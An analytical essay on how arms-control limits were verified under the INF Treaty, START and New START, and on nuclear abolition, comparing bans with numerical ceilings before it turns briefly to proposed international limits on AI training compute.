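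Much of the disagreement was about spare missiles, which can be kept in storage and used to reload a launcher after it fires. The Pentagon had long assumed at least one reload for each launcher. According to the Tribune, other Defense Intelligence Agency estimates exceeded 1,200, because two separate indications suggested that the Soviets had five missiles for every launcher. As in the dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, the conclusion could change with one uncertain multiplier, in this case the number of missiles per launcher.

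Choosing zero over 100 warheads did not resolve the uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviets had. The CIA's revised estimate of 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency's current upper estimate of 1,200 differed by 500 missiles, about 15 times the 33 SS-20s that the Reykjavik formula would have allowed. If the Soviets had hidden several hundred missiles, the United States would have faced almost the same problem under a limit of 33 as under a ban.

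The ban did make hidden missiles less useful. Nitze argued in his December speech that the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being detected. Carlucci said the missiles would quickly lose their military value. Weinberger told Helms that he did not know whether the Soviets had 200 more missiles, but that any they had would soon become unreliable. Under the Reykjavik ceiling, by contrast, the Soviets could have used their 33 lawful missiles to train crews and check the design.

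When the Soviets asked to destroy missiles by launching them, American negotiators objected that the flight data could help the Soviets keep a secret stock reliable. The United States eventually accepted up to 100 such launches in the first six months, and the parties agreed to transmit no flight measurements except those needed for safety. They could also burn missile stages on the ground, as long as they attached no instruments.

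Nitze's argument is weakest in the first few years of a ban, when the hidden missiles are still fairly new and many people in the army know how to operate them. It also relies on intelligence agencies noticing training and tests, which is easier if the cheater needs many of them. After 21 days of hearings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was guardedly satisfied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*, the committee concluded that fears of satellites missing significant violations were "probably" unfounded. The committee had already recommended the treaty by 17 votes to 2, and the full Senate approved it on 27 May 1988.

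### Drawing the category

The treaty covered ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A ballistic missile is a rocket that coasts to its target after its engines burn out. Each part of the treaty's definition affected what verifiers had to find out.

Banning conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones made the treaty much easier to verify. The Soviet draft of April 1987 already made no distinction between them, and Reagan overruled Weinberger, who argued for keeping some conventional missiles. If those had been allowed, inspectors who found a cruise missile in the banned range would have had to determine whether its warhead was nuclear. The ban also required the United States to give up a conventional weapon in which, according to critics of the treaty, it had the better technology.

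For similar reasons, the negotiators banned the missiles but not their nuclear explosives. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says that verifying the destruction of warhead devices would have been very difficult. Each side therefore removed the nuclear device and guidance system before destroying a missile. Helms complained that the Soviets could put the explosives on new weapons, and Carlucci answered that this would require some redesign and testing. The treaty reduced the number of missiles that could carry warheads without revealing how many warheads either side still had.

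The lower range limit could have caused an immediate dispute over the SS-23, a new and highly mobile Soviet missile. The Soviets said its range was only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the ban. Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include it anyway, and the treaty listed it by name, so neither government had to prove how far it flew. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of the missiles, and his own military heavily criticised Gorbachev for it.

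A list of named missiles could not settle whether the treaty banned missiles not yet designed. An opponent of the treaty raised this problem in a January 1988 newspaper column, also in the CIA's files. The Soviets could lawfully keep the Scud B, which had a range of 300 kilometres. The opponent asked how, if they built a longer-range successor, the West would know its range unless the Soviets tested it at full distance.

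The ban also applied only to the two superpowers. Richter reports that East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria operated the same types of shorter-range missiles as the Soviet forces. These countries and West Germany chose to destroy their missiles between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's verification system. Until then, an observer who saw such a missile in Eastern Europe had to know who owned it before calling it a violation.

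The ban itself included a small permanent ceiling. The United States wanted to keep using certain rockets of the banned range in missile-defence research, and the Soviets agreed. To stop either side from keeping a weapon by calling it research, the treaty limited each to 35 launchers for these rockets and required the rockets' stages to be distinct from those of the banned missiles.

The term "ground-launched" created the most troublesome boundary. Missiles fired from ships and aircraft stayed lawful, but a cruise missile designed for a ship can be fired from land with a suitable launcher. Russia accused the United States of creating such a launcher by basing the Mk 41 on land. The Mk 41 is a set of vertical launch tubes that American warships use for several kinds of missile, including Tomahawk cruise missiles with ranges far above 500 kilometres. In 2016 the United States opened a missile-defence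 base at Deveselu, Romania, that used the Mk 41.

Washington replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk, and that it held only interceptors, which the treaty exempted. Someone looking at the tubes could not have told who was right. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty lapsed, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41 in California. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire such a missile with the right equipment, which made Russia's worry easier to understand, but it did not show that the Romanian base had broken the treaty.

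### The 9M729

Since 2014, the United States had been making a more serious accusation against Russia, over a cruise missile it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) cites a U.S. finding that this missile was distinct from two others that observers had discussed, the R-500 cruise missile and the RS-26 ballistic missile. The two governments could hardly argue about the missile's range until they were talking about the same missile.

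Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the evidence publicly in November 2018. The treaty allowed either side to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any distance. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500. Each flight could pass as lawful on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

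This inference depends on knowing that both series of flights used the same missile. The United States did not publish the data behind that judgment, so outsiders could not check it. America's NATO allies, which had received American intelligence briefings, endorsed the conclusion in December 2018. Their endorsement makes the accusation more credible, but it was not an independent test.

Russia admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly farther than the treaty allowed. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed a launch canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. They said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, slightly less than the older version's, because it carried a heavier warhead. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range from such a display. The treaty's commission for discussing disputes could not compel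 Russia to demonstrate the missile in flight.

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and on 4 December his secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. President Putin said the same day that Russia would suspend its own obligations, and the Department of Defense dates the formal suspension to 4 March. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report.

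After the treaty ended in 2019, Russia said that it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by this voluntary promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

A ceiling of 100 warheads would probably not have prevented the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Before counting the missile towards the 100, the United States would have had to prove that its range exceeded 500 kilometres, which Russia denied. Russia could also have hidden the missile's test flights among lawful ones. Banning the whole category removed the need to count permitted missiles, but verifying either rule still required looking for undeclared SS-20s and determining the range of new missiles.

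The ceiling might have had one advantage over the ban, because two governments that still owned missiles of this class would have had a reason to keep inspecting each other. With nothing left to count, they let their inspection rights expire in 2001. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s.

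## How numerical ceilings were verified under START and New START

The United States and Russia kept inspecting each other for weapons that both still owned. They verified ceilings on their long-range nuclear forces for 15 years under START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which expired in December 2009, and again under New START from 2011. Both treaties allowed each side hundreds of missiles, yet American officials concluded that they could verify most of the limits.

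| Limit on each side | START (signed July 1991) | New START (signed April 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000, with no more than 4,900 on missiles | 1,550 |
| Warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles | 1,100 | No separate limit |
| Warheads on the heaviest intercontinental missiles | 1,540, on 154 missiles | No separate limit |

New START also set a ceiling of 800 on launchers and bombers, including launchers with no missile in them. This limited how quickly either side could add stored missiles to its force.

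### Turning a count into a yes-or-no test

Under New START, each side gave the other a database of its long-range weapons, listing their types, numbers and exact locations, and updated it every six months. Between updates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a party had to notify the other whenever it moved a weapon from one declared facility to another, and at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and the database showed which identifiers belonged at which site. START had recorded identifiers only for mobile intercontinental missiles.

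Inspectors then checked the database against what they found. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. A Type One inspection combined two visits that START had treated separately, so the 18 were roughly equivalent to 28 under the older treaty. Inspections began in April 2011, and the quota allowed each side 162 in the nine years before the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them.

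Suppose an American inspector at a Russian depot reads the serial number on a missile. If the database lists that missile at that depot, the inspector has found no violation. If it lists the missile somewhere else or not at all, Russia has broken the treaty, and the inspector can establish this without knowing how many missiles Russia owns.

Fetter and Garwin had proposed something similar in their work on tags. They imagined a neutral judge who held a list of permitted weapons and answered questions such as "Is tank number 1197 allowed in zone 11?" They also argued that evidence from an ordinary count is easy to dispute, because a total that seems too high may only make people doubt the data.

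The ceiling itself then requires only arithmetic, since anyone can add up the declared weapons and compare the total with the limit.

The location rules also helped expose undeclared missiles, even where no inspector was present. Satellite images cannot show a serial number, but they may show a missile at a place where the database lists none. A country could claim that such a missile was in transit, because a non-deployed missile could spend up to 30 days travelling between facilities. The other side could then check whether it had been notified of the move.

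A serial number is weaker protection than one of Fetter and Garwin's tags, because the owner stamps it and could put the same number on two missiles. The owner would still have to keep the other side from noticing the two missiles in different places. No identifier helps detect a missile that the other side never sees, so a hidden stockpile was as much of a problem under New START as under the INF Treaty.

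### Counting warheads without looking at them

A missile's identifier does not reveal how many warheads it carries. START avoided most of this problem with a counting rule. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the largest number the owner had tested on it. They then counted launchers, assumed that each one held a missile, and multiplied by the agreed number. An American submarine with 24 Trident missiles counted as carrying 24 × 8 = 192 warheads, however many were on board.

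The rule depended on knowing what each type of missile could do. START therefore required each side to broadcast most of its flight-test measurements without encryption, so that the other could tell how many warheads a missile released or simulated releasing.

The rule made warhead counts less accurate. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. Under START, they still counted as carrying a total of 768 nuclear warheads.

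For bombers, by contrast, the counting rules understated the number of warheads. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it might carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber equipped for such cruise missiles counted as ten, though it might carry 20. The national security adviser Brent Scowcroft (1989), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told President Bush that this avoided the need to verify a bomber's actual load, which could change rapidly. An attached staff paper estimated that the United States would probably deploy more than 9,000 warheads under the ceiling of 6,000. START was therefore easier to verify partly because it limited an agreed count, which could differ from the actual number by thousands of warheads.

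New START kept a fixed number for bombers, one warhead each, but counted the actual warheads on missiles. Counting them was fairer than assigning a fixed number, but harder to check. At the start of a Type One inspection at a missile or submarine base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their secrets, provided the inspectors could still count them.

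Even a sample of ten missiles a year made lying risky. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, a random sample of ten would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one overloaded missile. If Russia had overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%. The inspections were therefore much better at catching a large programme of cheating than a few extra warheads. An overloaded missile would have proved that Russia's declaration was false, though not that its total exceeded 1,550.

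### What American intelligence could and could not monitor

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), published before the treaty took effect, is the most candid public assessment of START. It summarised a classified study of more than 160 pages. The committee agreed with the intelligence agencies that they could monitor most of the treaty well.

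It said the agencies could count deployed missiles in silos, missiles on submarines and heavy bombers with "virtual certainty". They also thought they could adequately count deployed mobile missiles. They had high confidence in the number of warheads they should credit to each type of missile, and in their ability to notice if someone restored a destroyed launcher.

They were much less sure how many mobile missiles the former Soviet forces kept in storage, how many warheads were on some missiles, and what cruise missiles the bombers carried. In 1990 the Soviet Union had declared that each of its SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads, and the CIA's director acknowledged that the agencies could not tell whether this was true. The committee thought ten warhead inspections a year would help over time, at least for missiles in silos.

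The director said the agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for stored missiles, but he ruled out a large programme to hide several hundred or more. The dispute over undeclared SS-20s was similar, which suggests that the difficulty came from the missiles' mobility and would have existed under a ban too.

American negotiators chose to accept some of the uncertainty. They had wanted permanent inspectors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, to account for every motor, but gave this up in return for Soviet concessions on two American bombers, the B-1 and B-2. START therefore allowed such monitoring only at the plants that assembled finished mobile missiles. The chief American negotiator admitted that this reduced confidence that nobody was building extra missiles elsewhere.

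The committee's general confidence also depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. It wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Russia had little military reason to cheat, but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. The official conclusion that START was "effectively verifiable" thus rested partly on a judgment about Russia's intentions and capacity to cheat, which might not apply to a more determined opponent.

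### Mobile missiles: a proposed ban that became a ceiling

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains. The United States proposed that START ban these missiles, partly because American forces would be unable to find and destroy them in a war, and partly because American intelligence might be unable to count them.

The ban was also a bargaining position. In *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)*, Lehman, the chief American negotiator, advised Reagan to keep it because dropping it would give the Soviets something they had not earned. Meanwhile, he wanted permission to ask the Soviets how they would resolve American worries about verification.

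Scowcroft's memorandum for a National Security Council meeting on 15 June 1989 argues that if the United States could not count Soviet mobile missiles accurately, the Soviets might hide enough of them to matter and bring them out in a crisis. The staff paper adds that Washington's standard required it to detect virtually any cheating, and that this was a major reason for proposing a ban. It also notes that anything that makes a mobile missile easier to count tends to make it easier to attack, which defeats the purpose of making it mobile.

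A ban would not have made hidden missiles easier to find, and a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1988) asked how the administration expected to verify the ban.

By June 1989 the proposed ban conflicted with Bush's request that Congress pay for two American mobile missiles, the MX on trains and the smaller Midgetman on trucks. He promised congressional leaders that he would drop the ban if they funded both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Appears to Win Significant Congressional Support for Missile Plan*. Secretary of State Baker then announced the change, with the same condition, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations* reported.

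In February 1990 two leading senators warned Bush that Congress would not keep funding these programmes without a breakthrough in arms control. The following month he proposed that the two sides consider eliminating mobile missiles with more than one warhead, according to the Office of the Historian, which publishes American diplomatic records. The prospect of the United States having its own mobile missiles had changed in the nine months since Scowcroft's memorandum, while Soviet missiles had probably not become much harder to count.

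The Soviet Union refused a ban, and START set several ceilings instead. Besides the 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile missiles, each side could keep 250 mobile missiles and 110 launchers in reserve. Burt, who led the American delegation, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that the limit of 250 would cover the SS-24 whether it was meant for a train or a silo. The Soviets had wanted to exclude the silo version, which would have required inspectors to tell the two apart.

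The parties also monitored the gates of the final assembly plants, recorded serial numbers and notified each other when mobile missiles left their main bases for exercises. When a side retired a launcher, it had to cut up the mechanism that raised the missile and shorten the vehicle so it could no longer carry a missile.

New START dropped most of these extra rules. By then the United States had 15 years of records of missiles entering and leaving the Russian force. Production had also fallen from dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s to fewer than ten, so Russia had few to spare for a secret stockpile. One American inspector described the work at the Votkinsk gates as "very monotonous", because months could pass without a missile to inspect. Practice had made the ceiling easier to verify, but much of the improvement came from Russia being too poor to build many missiles.

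Under New START, it was still unclear what counted toward the limits. The treaty defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device", and a railway carriage does not propel itself. Ford, the former verification official, was among those who asked whether Russia could therefore deploy missiles on trains outside the limits. The Congressional Research Service thought a broader definition elsewhere in the treaty covered rail-based missiles. Neither side had such missiles at the time, so they did not have to settle the question.

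### Sea-launched cruise missiles

Limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines were even harder to verify. Thomas (1989), in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs*, explains that the missiles were small and easy to hide, and that they fit in ordinary torpedo tubes. The nuclear and conventional versions of the American Tomahawk looked nearly identical. The US Navy planned to put about 4,000 Tomahawks on some 200 vessels, and more than 80% of the missiles would be conventional.

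Counting rules worked badly for sea-launched cruise missiles. A rule could have counted every launch tube as holding a nuclear missile, but the United States planned to arm only about one in five Tomahawks with nuclear warheads, so the rule would have greatly overstated the American total. It would have fit the Soviet force better, because the Soviet Union's long-range sea-launched cruise missiles were reportedly all nuclear and carried on fewer than ten submarines.

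Thomas argues that banning the nuclear version would essentially remove the counting problem. The recognition problem would remain, because conventional Tomahawks would stay on the same ships. A navy could also turn a conventional missile into a nuclear one by changing the warhead. At the time, the American officer in charge of the programme said this meant replacing the front third of the missile at a depot on shore. Thomas warned that a warhead designed for quick insertion would make the switch much easier, and an American laboratory had already developed one for other missile systems.

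Thomas proposed a compromise that would have kept inspectors off the ships. American Tomahawks went back to one of two plants for maintenance about every three years. Inspectors there could tag each missile on its first visit and later check that its warhead still matched the tag. After three years, an untagged missile arriving for maintenance would be evidence of cheating. A cheater would need a second, secret set of missiles with its own maintenance depots. Thomas conceded that inspections could not rule out a hidden stockpile that never went to sea.

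The Soviets wanted binding limits and offered intrusive inspections. The United States refused, and the two sides left these missiles to a separate political agreement without START's verification provisions. Verification was technically difficult, but Washington also had little interest in solving the problem. The Joint Staff told the Senate committee in 1992 that the United States had not been able to identify any verifiable restrictions. It also said that keeping the missiles, especially the conventional ones the United States had just used in the Persian Gulf, mattered more than any threat from Russia's missiles. Thomas had already suspected that American pessimism about verification came more from fear of limits on the US Navy than from fear of Soviet missiles.

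### Why the inspections ended

Both sides met New START's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, 76 below the ceiling. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American officials had been saying the treaty was holding up.

Inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia blocked their return. That November it postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. Russia complained that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites and later cited American conduct over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association.

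On 31 January 2023, the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, but did not accuse it of deploying too many warheads. The department thought Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia would suspend its participation in New START, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications a week later. The United States withheld its own data in March and its notifications from June. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

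The American judgment then became less certain. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it could not say whether Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads all year, because Russia had been close to the ceiling at its last update and might at times have slightly exceeded it. The total could change whenever a submarine went in for long maintenance or a missile went into storage, and the United States no longer received notice of either. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

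An American official said there was no evidence of Russian non-compliance. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, calls this statement misleading if the United States could not monitor compliance. The objection is fair against any precise claim that Russia had fewer than 1,550 warheads, but it is weaker against the finding on large violations, because satellites and other national sensors could still count silos, submarines and bombers.

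The breakdown was political. Russia shut the inspectors out after a war had ruined relations, and the inspectors had not caught Russia with extra warheads. Even so, the breakdown exposed a technical weakness of ceilings, because a count becomes a less reliable guide to current numbers as it ages. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had not exchanged data under the treaty for almost three years.

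## Why a small violation can matter more under a ban

A ceiling leaves each side with weapons of its own, which limits what the other can gain by hiding a few more. If two countries may each keep 100 missiles and one of them hides 20, it has 120 against 100, and its rival can still retaliate. If the limit is zero and one of them hides 20, it has 20 against none. Finding any one of those 20 would prove a breach of the ban, as Glitman said. But failing to find them would be much more dangerous under the ban than under the ceiling, where inspectors might miss all 20 without much harm.

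Ford makes the same comparison with the figures in New START. He argues that American security would perhaps not suffer gravely if Russia deployed 1,566 warheads instead of the permitted 1,550. But if nobody else had any, 16 warheads would have vast military importance, and even one might if its owner could deliver it to another country's capital.

### Wiesner's relation

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, that the fewer weapons a treaty leaves in place, the more certain its inspectors must be that nobody has hidden any. Two countries that keep large missile forces can tolerate some doubt about a small secret force, but they need much more assurance if they have outlawed missiles.

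Wiesner calculated how many missiles a cheater would need to win. Suppose each side keeps 200 missiles in hardened underground shelters. If half of the attacker's missiles land more than a mile from their targets, the attacker has to fire several at each shelter. It would need 1,000 missiles for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. Since it may lawfully own 200, it would have to build 800 in secret, and Wiesner thought that even a modest inspection effort would detect this. He also warned readers to treat such calculations with suspicion, because the result depends heavily on the missiles' accuracy.

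At the same ratio of five attacking missiles to each target, a disarming attack requires fewer hidden missiles as lawful forces shrink. With 100 lawful missiles on each side, the attacker needs 400 hidden ones. With 20 on each side it needs 80, and with five it needs only 20, which would add little to a lawful force of 100.

Wiesner proposed that each side begin with perhaps 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons and fairly little inspection, then make deeper cuts as the inspectors proved themselves. He hoped this would settle a dispute dating from 1946. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the United States wanted a working system of control before it gave anything up, while the Soviet Union wanted to disarm first and regarded inspection without disarmament as spying. Wiesner's plan would let the Soviet Union put off the most intrusive inspections and leave the West with enough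 missiles that a few hidden Soviet ones would not matter.

Disarmament makes only some parts of verification harder. Wiesner expected that largely disarmed countries would have no military secrets to protect and could admit inspectors more freely. He also estimated that monitoring total disarmament would probably take no more inspectors than a system the West proposed in 1958 to warn of surprise attacks. That system would have limited no weapons, but it needed constant observation at many places and very fast communications. His relation therefore describes how certain inspectors must be, and the number of inspectors a treaty requires may not follow it.

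### Abolishing nuclear weapons

Ford finds it hard to imagine a more difficult verification task than policing a world without nuclear weapons. He argues that under the Nitze-Baker standard of catching militarily significant breaches in time, the acceptable margin of error would fall almost to zero. That margin would also depend on how much doubt the most vulnerable country could tolerate. The United States might live with some doubt about a few foreign warheads, but a country as small as Israel could tolerate much less.

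Inspectors can't yet measure nuclear material that precisely. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and even well-run plants lose track of some of what they handle. Ford cites a Japanese plant that could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium after 15 years of operation. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so the missing plutonium could in principle have made about 25. The shortfall may be only measurement error and residue in the pipes, but inspectors can't confirm that from the accounts alone.

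Fetter and Oelrich estimate how much each nuclear-armed country could hide. They assume that inspectors could confirm its declared stock of bomb material to within about 5%. They also assume that a government which destroyed or falsified its records could be confident of hiding a fifth of that margin, or 1% of everything it had produced. Using stock estimates published in 2005, they get these results:

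| Country | Stock, in weapons' worth of material | Amount it could hide, in weapons' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60,000 | 600 |
| United States | 40,000 | 400 |
| France | 2,000 | 20 |
| China | 1,000 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 1,000 | 10 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 50–70 each | 1 each |
| North Korea | 5 | 0 |

The 1% figure is a rule of thumb, and some stocks, including North Korea's, have grown since 2005. But the estimates for the two largest powers resemble Wiesner's from 1960, when he put the uncertainty about past production at 50 to 500 large weapons.

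A treaty can't reduce this uncertainty just by setting a lower limit, because the uncertainty comes from what a country made in the past. Four hundred secret American weapons would be a modest addition to an arsenal of thousands, but they would be the only nuclear force in the world if every other country had disarmed.

Hidden weapons would be very hard to find. According to Fetter and Oelrich, an ordinary truck could carry dozens of weapons, and a building the size of a family house could hold them. Detectors can pick up even an unshielded weapon only within about 100 metres. Russia or the United States would have hundreds or even thousands of suitable hiding places within a few hours' drive of a naval or air base.

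### The case that a ban could be verified

Fetter and Oelrich nevertheless believe that inspectors could verify a ban well enough. They dispute Ford's premise that one weapon, or 16, would be decisive. A cheater would need dozens to hold off reprisals and to stop other countries from rebuilding their arsenals, and dozens more to allow for losses and malfunctions. They therefore put a militarily significant violation at several dozen to 100 deliverable weapons.

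Fetter and Oelrich cite about 50 international crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. That side prevailed in three-quarters of them, but they attribute all but one of these successes to its overwhelming conventional strength. They also point to nuclear powers that lost to countries without the bomb, such as the United States in Vietnam. They admit that this evidence is only suggestive, since a violation of a nuclear ban would differ from any past crisis. In many of the crises they count, a second nuclear power was in the background, but after abolition a violator would face no other nuclear power.

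They also argue that a hidden arsenal is useless for threats until its owner reveals it. After that, the owner would have perhaps six months to two years before other countries rebuilt their own weapons. This assumes those countries keep the ability to rebuild and do not give in first.

Fetter and Oelrich think people are more likely than detectors to expose a hidden arsenal, because somebody has to guard and maintain it. A treaty could offer large rewards and protection to anyone who reported a violation, and inspectors could interview weapons workers in private. Maintenance itself might also expose the arsenal. Most modern warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years, so keeping them working would require a secret supply. (Simpler weapons can do without it.) Fetter and Oelrich expect confidence in compliance to grow significantly after 10 to 20 years,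 but they think high confidence might take several decades, until the present generation of weapons scientists has gone.

In the meantime, by their own figures, Russia could hide six times as many weapons as their upper estimate of a militarily significant violation, and the United States four times as many. They call these two countries the main challenge and say that only extensive openness could reassure everyone else. Their argument is much stronger for the other seven countries, which could hide 20 weapons at most.

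The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) had similarly concluded that no inspection system could account for every weapon by technical means alone, and that states would probably demand more confidence as the numbers approached zero. The Stimson Center (1997) also accepted that some risk would remain, but thought verification might reduce it to a level that governments would tolerate for the sake of abolition.

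Letting every country keep the means to rebuild its arsenal would make a few hidden weapons less decisive. The National Academy of Sciences committee saw a serious drawback in this, because lawful weapons work would be very useful to a secret programme and would make illegal work harder to notice. It also breaks the third of the four conditions for an easily verified ban, that the weapon's support has no lawful reason to continue, so a small violation would be harder to prove. Ford cites Schelling's warning that countries able to rebuild might race one another to do so in a crisis.

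### Checking an arsenal that no longer exists

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs, took them apart and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk first admitted in March 1993 that the bombs had existed, after IAEA inspectors had spent more than a year checking the nuclear material South Africa had declared.

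The inspectors had no bombs left to count, so they concentrated on the uranium. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the amount South Africa declared. If the plant had made much more than declared, some might still be hidden. Fetter and Oelrich say the original records and the chance to interview people from the programme played a major part in making the declaration believable.

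The agency found no sign that any material was missing. It could not prove that every kilogram was there, because calculations of a plant's past output always have some margin of error. But the margin mattered little because South Africa's programme was so small. By Fetter and Oelrich's 1% rule, the country could have hidden less than one bomb's worth of material.

The same method would leave far more doubt about a large arsenal. The graphite in an old reactor changes as the reactor runs, so inspectors can measure it to estimate, within about 2%, how much plutonium the reactor produced. Fetter and Oelrich estimate Russia's plutonium at 145 tonnes, and 2% of that is 2.9 tonnes, enough for about 360 weapons. Governments can also forge records or lose them by accident.

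Inspectors can be more confident in their conclusions when they only have to check a particular site. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a practice inspection at a Swiss military facility that used procedures modelled partly on New START.

Iraq shows that a failure to find weapons may prove little. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites and missed its covert nuclear programme. The United States and Britain later made the opposite mistake. Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not fully document the destruction. In 2003 the two governments treated the gaps in its account as evidence of hidden stockpiles, but searchers found none after the invasion.

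### Bans that leave other weapons in place

The INF Treaty largely avoided the problem of small violations because it banned only one part of each side's nuclear force. Both countries kept thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. A hidden SS-20 could have hit targets in Europe, but so could Soviet missiles that the treaty allowed, and the United States could have retaliated for an attack by either. Even if the highest American estimates of undeclared SS-20s had been correct, they could not have disarmed the United States.

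Inspectors could therefore have the simplicity of a ban without having to find every last missile. The weapons that the INF Treaty still permitted made a few hidden missiles matter less, as Wiesner wanted a remaining deterrent to do for disarmament in general. They also limited what the treaty achieved, since the Soviet Union could still destroy the same European cities with other missiles.

This defence of partial bans depends on the permitted weapons offsetting the forbidden one. If hidden weapons could do something that the other side's permitted weapons could neither deter nor counter, a few of them might be decisive even if both sides had plenty of other arms.

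### Ease of proof and required sensitivity

How hard a rule is to verify depends on how easily inspectors can prove a breach of a given size and how small a breach they must be able to find. In the earlier worked example, a breach of a given size was easier to prove under the ban, but the example did not cover the second factor.

Wiesner's ratio gives a rough answer to the second question for ceilings, because it shows how many hidden missiles a disarming attack would require. For a ban, the number depends on whether one accepts Ford's view or Fetter and Oelrich's. The table keeps the odds from the worked example, a 5% chance of exposing each hidden missile under a ban and 1% under a ceiling with tags:

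| Rule | Hidden missiles that would matter | Chance of proof in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 200 | 800 | over 99.9% |
| Ceiling of 100 | 400 | 98% |
| Ceiling of 20 | 80 | 55% |
| Ceiling of 5 | 20 | 18% |
| Ban, if it takes 100 to matter | 100 | 99% |
| Ban, if it takes 16 | 16 | 56% |
| Ban, if one is enough | 1 | 5% |

For any given number of hidden missiles, inspectors are more likely to prove a violation under a ban. But they are more likely to catch a violation large enough to matter under a ceiling of 200, because it would have to be enormous. Verification gets steadily less reliable as the ceiling falls from 200 to five. Going from five to zero makes it more reliable if a cheater still needs 16 or 100 missiles, but less reliable if one is enough.

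The odds are invented, and the calculation for ceilings treats a disarming attack as the only danger. Like the earlier example, the table assumes that inspectors find each missile independently. Nuclear warheads would also be much harder to find than missiles. Even with better assumptions, the main difficulty for a ban would remain that its advantage depends on how many hidden weapons are enough to matter. Ford's estimate of that number differs from Fetter and Oelrich's by a factor of up to 100. Governments considering a ban on large AI training runs would have to settle a similar question about hidden data centres.

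## Banning large training runs or allocating compute to each country

A treaty on AI training could set a threshold ban, under which nobody anywhere may use more than X FLOP to train a model, or a quota, under which no country may have more than N H100-equivalents on its territory. Under the ban, countries could still own any number of chips and train any number of smaller models. The quota would limit how many chips they had but not how they used them.

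Both rules are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology for enforcing such rules, places international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage".

### Proposed limits on training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them include a number for X.

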